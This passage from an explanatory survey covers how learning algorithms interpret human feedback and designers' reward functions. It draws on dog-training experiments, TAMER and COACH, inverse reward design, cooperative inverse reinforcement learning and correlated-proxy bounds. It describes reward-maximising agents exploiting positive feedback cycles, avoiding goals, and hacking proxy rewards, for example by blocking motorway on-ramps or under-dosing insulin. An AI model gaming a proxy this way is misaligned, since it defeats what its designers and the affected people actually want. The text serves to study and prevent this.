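The learner then takes the action most likely to be correct on each tile, which requires a model of how teachers respond. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, the longer paper that Ho, Cushman and colleagues published next, in 2019, gives feedback $f$ a likelihood of $1/(1+e^{-2f})$ if the action was correct and $1/(1+e^{2f})$ if it was wrong. The ratio of these likelihoods is $e^{2f}$, so praise ($f = 0.5$) multiplies the odds that an action is correct by about 2.7, and treats ($f = 1$) multiply them by about 7.4. If a tile has three exits and the learner starts with no preference, praising one exit once raises its probability of being correct from 33% to 58%.

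Suppose the teacher praises every correct step, scolds every wrong one and gives treats when the dog enters the house. The dog goes up, up and right to a tile next to the house, earning three praises. It then goes down twice through the garden and is scolded both times. A step to the left takes it out of the garden and back to the starting tile, which earns a fourth praise. The circuit earns $4 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = +1$, and the dog can repeat it. The direct route earns 2.5, but only once, because entering the house ends the episode.

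Ho and colleagues call such a circuit a *positive reward cycle*. At a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever has a return of about 17.0, compared with 2.46 for the direct route, so a reward-maximising dog never goes in. At 0.5, the circuit is worth 0.81 and the direct route 1.00, so the dog goes home under the same feedback. Limiting the episode's length does not solve the problem. With ten steps and no discounting, the dog would get a higher total, 3.5, by circling once before going in. The action-signalling learner does not add up the feedback, so it has no reason to circle. Walking the circuit once gives it evidence that both steps into the garden were wrong.

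In the first experiment of 2015, 39 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, gave feedback on 24 steps. Each step involved a different dog, so nobody was reacting to what a dog had done before. For 36 of the 39, the feedback on the six steps of the circuit added up to more than zero, and the average was +1.20. About nine in ten said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, which suggests that most of them believed dogs can weigh later praise against an earlier scolding.

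But people did not all teach the same way. In the 2019 analysis of this experiment, 15 participants rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, much as the action-signalling model predicts. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto a path tile, including steps away from the house. A reward-maximising dog could collect praise at every step by walking back and forth. An action-signalling dog would also have trouble, because praise for steps in both directions would not show it the way home. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

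The labels on the slider made little difference. In a repeat with 80 people, half used labels for physical responses, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used labels for verbal ones, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people gave feedback that contained a positive cycle, compared with 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

Teachers do reduce their praise as a dog improves. In another experiment, 37 people trained a dog that they believed was learning from them but that actually followed a script. The dog improved over five days, performed perfectly for two and then walked the circuit. Feedback over the circuit now totalled +0.67 on average and was positive for 24 of the 37 people. When another 41 people saw seven perfect days first, the average was +0.19, not reliably different from zero. This is the best evidence in the two papers that people might eventually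 remove a positive reward cycle. But people were still praising the intermediate steps, and a reward-maximising learner would have exploited the earlier feedback long before its behaviour became perfect.

### Six learners and 180 teachers

A scripted dog cannot exploit its trainer's feedback, so in Experiment 3a of the 2019 paper, 180 people trained dogs that learned from the feedback they received. Each dog used one of six learning algorithms. Training lasted ten game days of at most ten steps each, and on one step in five the dog tried an action other than the one it currently ranked highest.

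Four of the algorithms maximised reward. Two of these were *model-free*, which means they learned the value of each action by trial and error, and two were *model-based*, which means they had the layout of the grid and could use it to plan. In each pair, one algorithm started with neutral expectations and the other with high expectations of untried actions. The remaining two algorithms were action-signalling. One began by treating all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely, and the other considered only the 398 that would make sense if each tile were good, bad or neutral.

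By the last few days, all six kinds of dog were about equally good at keeping to the path, but only the action-signalling dogs consistently went into the house, because the others had found the cycles in their teachers' feedback. Model-based dogs were harder to train than model-free ones, and optimistic dogs harder than neutral ones, because planning and exploration made them better at finding the most rewarding behaviour, which was not what the teachers wanted.

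The teachers could have corrected this by withholding praise for the intermediate steps, but they praised reward-maximising dogs for those steps about as much as action-signalling ones, and model-based dogs slightly more than model-free ones. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 180 people teaching dogs that never acted at random, and with another 180 teaching a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. Again, people had more success with the action-signalling learners and did not reduce their praise for the learners that exploited it.

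The dogs could all be trained. Ho and colleagues simulated 1,000 teachers for each algorithm and each of two fixed ways of giving feedback. In the incentive style, the teacher punishes steps into the garden and steps backwards along the path, gives a large reward for entering the house from the path, and gives no other feedback. This style taught all six algorithms. In the signalling style, the teacher also rewards each step forward and each step out of the garden. This style worked mainly for the action-signalling algorithms, although the neutral model-free learner did better than the other reward-maximisers because it explored less.

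The incentive style works for a reward-maximiser because the only positive reward is in the house, so no circuit has a positive total. It also works for an action-signalling learner, which can find the target action by elimination. From the second tile of the path, the dog can go up, down or right. The teacher punishes down because it leads backwards and right because it leads into the garden, so up is the only option left. If the teacher punished only entering the garden and rewarded only reaching the house, without punishing backward steps, an action-signalling learner would have no evidence about which way to walk along the path.

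The signalling style, by contrast, is reliable only for an action-signalling learner. Its signs are correct at every step, which is enough for that learner, but a reward-maximiser also depends on the total reward. A designer who cannot choose the algorithm could therefore ask teachers to use incentives, and reward-shaping theory offers a way to add intermediate rewards without creating cycles that the learner can repeat to collect more reward. A designer who can choose the algorithm can pick one that suits the feedback people already give.

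### Positive feedback and the end of an episode

People also tend to give more positive feedback than negative. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) looked at 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car out of a valley. Of these, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly positive reward even though their programs cleared fewer than ten lines a game.

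A bias toward positive feedback can teach a learner to avoid the goal when reaching it ends the episode. Suppose a trainer's feedback averages +0.5 a step. At a discount factor of 0.99, a learner that keeps moving forever collects $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$. A learner that reaches the goal in 19 steps collects about 8.7, plus whatever the trainer gives for arriving.

Knox and Stone first tested this on the simulated car. Nineteen people had already trained it with *TAMER*, an algorithm that learns to predict the trainer's reward for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. TAMER ignores all later rewards, so its discount factor is effectively 0. Knox and Stone used each of the 19 prediction models as a reward function for a learner that also counted later rewards. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance. With 0.99, 18 of them did. The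 cars that failed were collecting more predicted reward than the cars that succeeded.

But these trainers had been working with a short-sighted learner and may have adapted to it. So in a second study, each trainer taught a learner that used the discount factor being tested. The learner was a small robot on a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. It used VI-TAMER, which adds a planner to TAMER's predictions. The planner recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per move, so weak planning probably doesn't explain the failures. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 at each of five discount factors from 0 to 1.

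Success fell as the discount factor rose. The number of robots that reached the goal all five times differed significantly between discount factors of 0 and 1 (p = 0.0006), but not between 0 and 0.7. Thirty-five of the 42 trainers gave feedback that contained positive cycles, including half of those who gave mostly negative reward. At each discount factor, every robot that never reached the goal received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than every robot that did reach it.

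One remedy is to make the learner short-sighted, which is also used separately as a safety method. Earlier projects mostly did this without explaining why, using discount factors such as 0.7 or 0.75 for human rewards, when 0.9 or more is usual for programmed ones. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues, 2020) similarly found that people taught a Q-learning agent fairly efficiently when its discount factor was low and its learning rate was high, so that each piece of feedback had a large and mostly immediate effect.

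In the other remedy, Knox and Stone moved the robot back to the start each time it reached the goal and let the learner treat this as one continuous task. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward then adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the return of every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best. The same change would help with the dog. If entering the house took it back to the starting tile, it would earn 2.5 every four steps on the direct route and 1 every six steps on the circuit through the garden.

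With 107 trainers, this version of the task produced similar success at every discount factor below 1, and the rate of complete success was highest at 0.99. Far-sighted robots could now reach the goal with feedback that had kept them away from it in the episodic version.

Looking ahead also helped robots adapt to a change in their environment, a benefit the success rates do not measure. For each robot that had learned the task, Knox and Stone blocked its usual route just before the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, 9 of 19 robots found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. The short-sighted robots had learned a route to the goal, while some of the far-sighted ones had learned where the goal was. This matters to a designer who expects the environment to change after training.

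The remedy depends on good planning, though. In a further study, Knox and Stone replaced the full planner with one that mostly updated squares near the robot, as an algorithm might have to do in a much larger environment. The median number of steps before the robot first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250. Knox and Stone suspect the positive bias was again the cause. The trainer's praise gave squares near the robot positive values, while distant squares stayed at their initial value of 0, so the robot kept returning to familiar places.

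### Feedback on an improvement

The action-signalling learner and TAMER both assume that the feedback for a step doesn't depend on how the dog usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested that assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They told online participants that a dog was already bad, alright or good at reaching a yellow tile without crossing green ones. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog took a long detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. Each participant watched one of these behaviours for two episodes. In the third episode, every dog took the long detour.

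The first step of that third episode was therefore identical for everyone. On a scale from −50 to +50, participants rated it +9.8 on average if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The difference between the bad dog and each of the others was statistically significant, though the paper does not state how many people took part. An action-signalling learner would take the praise after bad behaviour as evidence that the detour was the target, when the teacher meant only that it was an improvement.

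MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles an advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}$ is the expected return if the dog takes action $a$ and then behaves as usual, and $V^{\pi}$ is the expected return if it behaves as usual throughout. Suppose crossing the green tiles is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +6 for a dog that always crosses the green tiles and −4 for a dog that always takes the shortest route. If a dog starts out always crossing the green tiles, the advantage of the shortest route falls from +10 to 0 by the time the dog always takes it, which would explain why teachers gradually stop praising a dog that has learned its task.

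The fit is imperfect. A dog that always takes the detour should get 0 for taking it again, because its behaviour has not changed, but participants gave this dog the most negative average of the three. Perhaps they were punishing it for not improving after two rounds of feedback, which a comparison with current behaviour does not capture.

If feedback is an advantage, a policy gradient algorithm can use it directly. MacGlashan and colleagues call theirs *COACH*, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. After feedback $f$ on action $a$ in state $s$, it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

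$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta}\, \pi_{\theta}(s,a)}{\pi_{\theta}(s,a)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A standard policy gradient method has to estimate the advantage from rewards, while COACH takes the person's number as the estimate. It does not add up future feedback, so the dog's circuit would not attract it. If the feedback really equals the advantage on average, the algorithm converges to a policy that no small change would improve. People can only estimate the learner's policy by watching it, so the guarantee holds to the extent that they judge it well.

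COACH and TAMER learned differently from a trainer's rewards on a wheeled robot with a camera. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first taught TAMER to stay by giving many quick rewards, which added up to a large number. Later, when the robot saw both objects and correctly stayed, the trainer gave it a single reward, and the robot drove off. TAMER learns to predict the size of the reward, so a small reward after a series of large ones lowered its prediction for staying below its prediction for driving forward. With COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely.

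COACH learned all five behaviours the trainer attempted, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. This shows that COACH can work on a real robot, but it is weak evidence about how well a member of the public would do with it, because the trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used the kinds of feedback that COACH supports.

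### What silence teaches

Algorithms also differ in how they treat a trainer's silence. For a reward-maximiser, silence is a reward of 0, worse than praise and better than a scolding. In COACH, silence means $f = 0$, which leaves the policy unchanged. The action-signalling learner of Ho and colleagues also learns nothing from silence, because the odds are multiplied by $e^{0} = 1$. In the grid study by Knox and Stone, however, the learner updated its model of the trainer's reward after every step, with or without feedback. Silence pulled the predicted reward towards 0, so when a trainer stopped praising a good action, the effect of the earlier praise slowly faded.

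None of these rules accounts for how often the trainer praises or scolds. Suppose a trainer praises 80% of correct actions but scolds only 20% of wrong ones. Silence then follows 20% of correct actions and 80% of wrong ones, so it divides the odds that an action was correct by four. If the trainer instead praises 20% of correct actions and scolds 80% of wrong ones, silence multiplies those odds by four. Robert Loftin and colleagues built an algorithm called SABL that accounts for these habits. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, SABL has parameters for how often a trainer gives explicit positive or negative feedback, and it can learn them during training.

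A learner that guesses wrong about a trainer's feedback habits can do worse than one that ignores silence. In the dog simulations, the incentive-style teacher said nothing when the dog took the first three correct steps. A learner that assumed frequent praise would take that silence as evidence against all three. SABL also assumes that feedback does not depend on the learner's current policy, so if a trainer stops praising a step because the dog has mastered it, SABL may interpret the silence as a sign that the trainer now doubts the step.

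### Beyond small grids and online teachers

The mathematics of a positive cycle does not depend on the size of the grid, but the experiments give only a rough idea of how often people create such cycles. The tasks had 9 or 30 squares and an obvious way to go round in circles, which is why Ho and colleagues chose theirs. Many tasks offer no way back to an earlier state, and in a task with a single choice, a reward-maximising learner and an action-signalling one respond to feedback in the same way.

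The interface may also have encouraged participants to judge each step separately, since the first dog experiment required them to respond to every step before they could continue. But Knox and Stone let their trainers press a key whenever they liked, and most of them also created positive cycles. This makes it less likely that the result was caused by one slider interface.

The experiments were short and gave participants little chance to discover what kind of learner they had. Knox and Stone found that most trainers working with discount factors of 0.99 or 1 gave more negative reward than positive, which could mean that people adapt or that those robots made more mistakes. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing feedback on the same correct steps, and found no sign that teachers reduced their praise when the learner exploited it. Neither result rules out that people would learn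 to adapt in this way over weeks, or after a short explanation of the algorithm. Knowing the algorithm may not be enough, since Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly create positive cycles by mistake.

Dogs and children can both learn to seek rewards, so Ho and colleagues infer that either people teach them badly or dogs and children treat much of the feedback as communication. They consider the second more likely, but their experiments measured only the teachers and included no real dogs or children. This uncertainty matters less to someone designing a learning algorithm than to a psychologist, because the designer can choose how the learner uses feedback and then test that choice with the people who will train it.

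## What must a learner assume to infer the designer's goal from a reward?

Just as the action-signalling dog needed a model of how its trainer gives feedback, a learner that treats a written reward function as evidence about a goal needs a model of how designers write rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues supply one in *inverse reward design*, the task of recovering the true reward from a written one. They start from the observation that a designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it leads to good behaviour in those, but may never have thought of others.

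### A written reward as evidence

The method describes each trajectory $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on grass and the number on dirt. A reward function is a list of weights, one for each feature, and a trajectory's reward is the weighted sum. The learner sees the proxy weights $\tilde w$ and the training environment $\tilde M$, but not the true weights $w^{*}$. It assumes that the designer chose the proxy with probability

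$$P(\tilde w \mid w^{*}, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right), \qquad \tilde\phi = E\left[\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature vector of the trajectories the designer expects from a robot that follows the proxy in training. The product $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ measures how good that behaviour is under the true reward, and $\beta$ measures how reliable the designer is. If one proxy leads to behaviour worth 3 and another to behaviour worth 2, a designer with $\beta = 1$ is 2.7 times as likely to write the first. With $\beta = 5$ the ratio is 148, and with $\beta = 0$ the designer writes rewards at random.

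Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

$$P(w^{*} \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)}{Z(w^{*})}\, P(w^{*})$$

The term $Z(w^{*})$ adds up the same exponential over all the proxies the designer might have written. This stops the learner from favouring a set of weights just because they give every trajectory a high reward. Calculating it exactly would require solving a planning problem for each proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one version, the learner treats $\tilde\phi$ as the average features of $\beta$ expert demonstrations and applies *inverse reinforcement learning*, an older family of methods that infer a reward from behaviour.

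To compute the likelihood, the learner mainly assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the training environment, by the designer's own true standard. The learner must also know what that environment was and assume that the designer correctly predicted how the learner would respond to the reward. If Alice, an engineer, expects a perfect planner and gets a learner that stops halfway, she has chosen her reward for behaviour that never happens. The true reward must be a weighted sum of the available features, and the learner must give it some prior probability. The designer's mistakes must also be random, so a designer who always forgets about noise doesn't fit the model.

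### Lava

In the paper's running example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't consider that the robot might encounter lava, and training contained none. Suppose the learner considers penalties of 0 and 100 equally likely for crossing a patch of lava. In the new environment, the direct route crosses some lava, and a detour carries a penalty of 4.

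Every training trajectory had a lava count of 0, so the product $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ is the same whether the lava penalty is 0 or 100. This holds for the proxy Alice wrote and for every other proxy she might have written, so $Z$ is also the same. The likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior stays at 50:50, so the lava weight in her code, whatever it is, is no evidence about what she wants. Crossing has an expected penalty of 50 and a worst-case penalty of 100, so the learner takes the detour, whereas a robot that took a lava weight of 0 literally would cross. A learner that used expected penalty to decide would cross only if the probability of the high penalty were below 4%.

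Now suppose the training environment did have lava on the direct route, and Alice still gave it a weight of 0. For simplicity, assume the only other proxy she might have written penalises lava enough to cause the detour, and let $\beta = 0.1$. If lava really costs 100, the chance that she would write the 0 is $e^{-10}/(e^{-10}+e^{-0.4})$, or about 0.00007. If lava costs nothing, the chance is $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or about 0.60. The probability of the high cost therefore falls from 50% to about 0.01%, and the learner crosses the lava. It draws a different conclusion from the same written reward because the training environment is different.

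The posterior alone does not make a learner cautious. If lava were equally likely to carry a reward of -100 or +100, its expected reward would be 0, and a learner that maximised expected reward would cross it to avoid losing 4 points of reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. It samples possible reward weights from the posterior, finds each trajectory's lowest reward under those weights, and picks the trajectory for which that lowest reward is highest. But the robot then also avoids good things that nobody mentioned, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers expect that the robot will eventually need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

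Worst-case planning also depends on a reference point, and changing it may change what the robot chooses. If the robot measures rewards relative to staying where it is, staying scores 0 under every set of weights, so the robot moves only if moving scores above 0 under all of them. In preliminary tests, the average features of the training trajectories worked best as the reference point, perhaps because the new maps resembled the old ones.

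The experiments took place on simulated grids called Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a detector for each type of terrain. Another version tested reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The inverse reward design learner had no evidence about which sensor Alice's goal depended on, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised. The hardest versions had no lava detector, and each square produced 50 numbers. The learner entered lava less often than a robot that took the proxy literally. Both did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label a lava square as the target.

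No human designer took part in the experiments. The proxy rewards were either random or set by a fixed rule, so the experiments tested the inference but not whether real designers behave as it assumes.

### One reward for each environment

A single reward for several environments is hard to tune, because a change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each training environment. The learner then multiplies the likelihoods:

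$$P(w^{*} \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(w^{*}) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w^{*}, \tilde M_i)$$

In a room with a vase and no people, for example, the designer only has to decide how far the robot should stay from the vase. A second reward, for a room with a person and no vase, specifies how far the robot should stay from the person, and the product combines the two.

The product assumes that each reward depends only on the true goal and its own environment. Designers would violate this assumption if they copied their first reward into the next four environments and adjusted a number or two. If the first reward contained a mistake, the learner would then treat the copied mistake as five independent pieces of evidence.

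In one study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set rewards for five grid maps, once with each map separately and once with all five together. Another study made the same comparison with a robot arm working near a person and fragile objects. Across the two studies, designing rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average and reduced *regret* (the shortfall from the best achievable true reward) in new environments by 69.8%. Participants in the grid study were shown the trajectory they were supposed to produce, so they only had to turn a known behaviour into numbers. Deciding what behaviour one wants may be harder. In follow-up experiments, the advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and otherwise the two methods performed about equally well.

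Several rewards can also give the learner more information than one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* models the designer's input as a message of $k$ bits and shows that a proxy built from it contains at most $k$ bits of information about the true reward. Anything else the learner believes about lava must come from its prior.

### When the human knows that the robot is learning

Alice wrote her reward without thinking about how the robot would reason from it. If she had known it was trying to infer her goal, she might have chosen a more informative signal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier modelled this situation as a game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the human knows it, so she has a reason to teach the robot and it has a reason to learn from her. Solving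 the game gives a policy for each player, which determines both the signal and its interpretation in one calculation. This makes the game one of the closest formal counterparts to designing a reward and a learner together.

Solving the game took a lot of computation at first, because the number of actions to consider grew exponentially with the number of reward functions the human might have. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed an exponential factor from this computation and relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally. In their solutions to larger problems, the simulated human chose actions that taught the robot, and the robot did better by interpreting them as teaching.

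Real people have not computed a solution to the game, and the robot may not know whether they are teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare the two possible mistakes, which are treating a literal human as pedagogic and treating a pedagogic human as literal. A *literal* human pursues the goal, while a *pedagogic* human acts to teach the goal to a robot that assumes literal behaviour. In their example, the robot knows that it may use the pavement and must learn whether it may also cross the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic human always takes the grass.

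Suppose the robot starts at 50:50 and sees the human take the pavement. If it assumes a literal human, its probability that grass is allowed drops to 1/3. If it assumes a pedagogic human, the probability drops to 0. A pedagogic robot facing a literal human can therefore be certain and wrong. A literal robot facing a pedagogic human only draws too weak a conclusion. The Brier score puts numbers on the four combinations:

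| Human | Robot assumes the human is | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in any game where the human and the robot share a payoff. Let $U_{PL}$ be the payoff when a pedagogic human meets a literal robot, and label the other pairs in the same way, with the human first. Then

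$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to the pedagogic human. The second holds because, with a literal robot, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to the literal human.

The literal robot therefore has the better worst case, but it isn't necessarily better on average, because the two mistakes in the ranking involve different kinds of human. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot scores about 0.056 higher than the literal robot with a pedagogic human and about 0.083 lower with a literal one. The pedagogic robot would be the better choice if more than 60% of people were teaching deliberately.

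Human data was less favourable to the pedagogic robot. Milli and Dragan used an experiment in which 60 people moved around grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others were also told that a learner would see their demonstration and that they would get the learner's points as a bonus. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot identified the reward function less often with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

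Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, which would hurt the pedagogic robot more, and they found some evidence for this. But estimating how pedagogic each person was did not help. They also found that the robot can make worse inferences when it uses a model that predicts people's actions better. This could happen, for example, if most steps are equally likely under several reward functions. A model could then get better at predicting those steps but worse at predicting the few that distinguish one goal from another.

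Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, had more success with a learner that estimates one of the speaker's intentions along with the goal. In their task, a speaker helps a learner choose mushrooms, either with an instruction to pick a particular one or with a description, such as how much blue ones are worth. The best remark depends on the horizon $H$, the number of choices the learner will make on its own. The speaker's objective is

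$$\frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}$$

In simulations, instructions worked best at a horizon of $H = 1$, where only the mushrooms in front of the learner matter. Descriptions worked better at longer horizons because they also apply to mushrooms the learner has not yet seen. The learner interprets the remark much as inverse reward design interprets a written reward, by inferring which goal would have made it a good thing to say. A learner that assumes the wrong horizon can infer the wrong goal, but estimating the horizon and the goal together reduced this risk. Allowing for uncertainty about the human may therefore help in some tasks but not in others.

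### Telling goals from mistakes

These methods all assume a known relationship between people's goals and their behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a learner could drop this assumption and infer from behaviour alone both what people want and where they go wrong. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The learner can observe only the policy $\pi = p(R)$.

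Suppose a hospital manager always leaves the far ward until last and often runs out of time to clean it. He may want every ward clean but be bad at planning his day. Or he may have no goals and simply follow this routine, which corresponds to a reward of 0 everywhere and a planner that ignores rewards. Or he may want to do exactly what he does, with a reward of 1 for each action he takes and a planner that always picks the highest immediate reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner produces the same behaviour, since he then gets −1 for each of those actions and always picks the lowest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call these last three explanations degenerate, but they fit his behaviour perfectly. Any reward function fits if it is paired with a suitable planner. Watching him for longer would not help, because this is true even if the learner knows his complete policy.

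The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object. A short program can compute the policy from any planner and reward that fit the behaviour, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate explanations are close to this minimum, because a short program can build each of them from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is more complex because it also has to separate the manager's goals from his biases. For any sensible pair there is also a pair of similar complexity with the opposite reward.

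The same reversal is possible in inverse reward design. The likelihood depends on the product $\beta w^{*}$, so changing the sign of both leaves it unchanged. The learner therefore cannot distinguish a designer who reliably picks good rewards for one goal from a designer who reliably picks the worst rewards for the opposite goal. It assumes that $\beta$ is positive and cannot confirm this from any reward the designer writes.

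If the learner can't rule out any reward function, then whatever policy it follows, some reward function would make its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

One reply is that simplicity depends on how it is measured. Kolmogorov complexity varies with the programming language, and the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a language designed to make it so. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and claim only that their results hold for "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined precisely. Another reply is to model specific biases. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This works if the list of biases is right, but behaviour alone cannot show that it is. A third approach treats apparent mistakes as the best use of limited time and computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this seems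 extremely difficult in practice and assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

They conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about goals or planning that it cannot derive from observation. They also note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. The argument is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to infer human values from data alone, but less of a problem for a designer who can tell the learner that the reward was an honest attempt to express the goal.

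Even a sensible assumption will be partly wrong, so it matters which errors the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate study this question in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). The answer depends on the kind of error. For example, suppose people choose each option with probability proportional to $e^{v/\tau}$, where $v$ is the option's value and $\tau$ measures how erratic their choices are. A learner that assumes twice the real $\tau$ infers values twice as large as the real ones, which does not change the best policy.

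A wrong discount factor is more harmful. Suppose the manager is indifferent between a clean room now and a clean ward ten steps later. If his discount factor is 0.8, the ward is worth $1/0.8^{10}$, or about 9.3 rooms. A learner that assumes 0.99 would conclude that it is worth about 1.1 rooms. If the delay were one step, the two figures would be 1.25 and 1.01, so the error grows with the delay.

### Assuming only a correlation

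A learner can also assume only that the proxy is a reasonable guide under ordinary conditions, without modelling the designer. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines ordinary conditions by a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. The proxy must have a correlation $r > 0$ with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under the base policy, but the two may differ by any amount elsewhere. The paper defines *reward hacking* as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

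One environment simulates motorway traffic with a few self-driving cars. The proxy reward is average speed, and the true reward penalises long commutes. With human drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy trained on speed alone blocks the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars on the ramps never arrive.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a new policy $\pi$ improves on the base policy $\pi_0$:

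$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $J$ is a policy's normalised return, $R$ the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy and $\sigma$ a standard deviation under the base policy. The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how far the new policy's states and actions depart from the base policy's. If $r = 0.6$ and $\chi^2 = 4$, the square root is 1.6. If the proxy return then rises by 1.8 standard deviations, the true return must rise by at least $(1.8-1.6)/0.6 \approx 0.33$ standard deviations. If the proxy return rises by only 1.5 standard deviations, the bound is negative and the true return may have fallen.

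Maximising the right-hand side means seeking proxy reward minus a penalty for unfamiliar situations. If the base policy never touches lava, $\chi^2$ is infinite for any policy that does, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The robot should then take the detour, as the inverse reward design learner does. It needs no prior on how bad lava is, but it does need a base policy that is already acceptable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes the related argument that, when a very capable system has a fixed objective based on outcomes, limiting its capabilities by the right amount can avert catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

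Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it compares the probabilities of actions and not the situations those actions lead to. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could stay close to the base policy at every step by giving slightly less insulin each time, and the patient's glucose would still drift far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best strength found for each penalty (higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands):

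| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy with $\chi^2$ penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| Proxy with $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

The penalty on states and actions prevented reward hacking in all three environments. It brought the policy close to the best available result in the traffic and glucose environments, but achieved little of the possible improvement in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political damage from restrictions.

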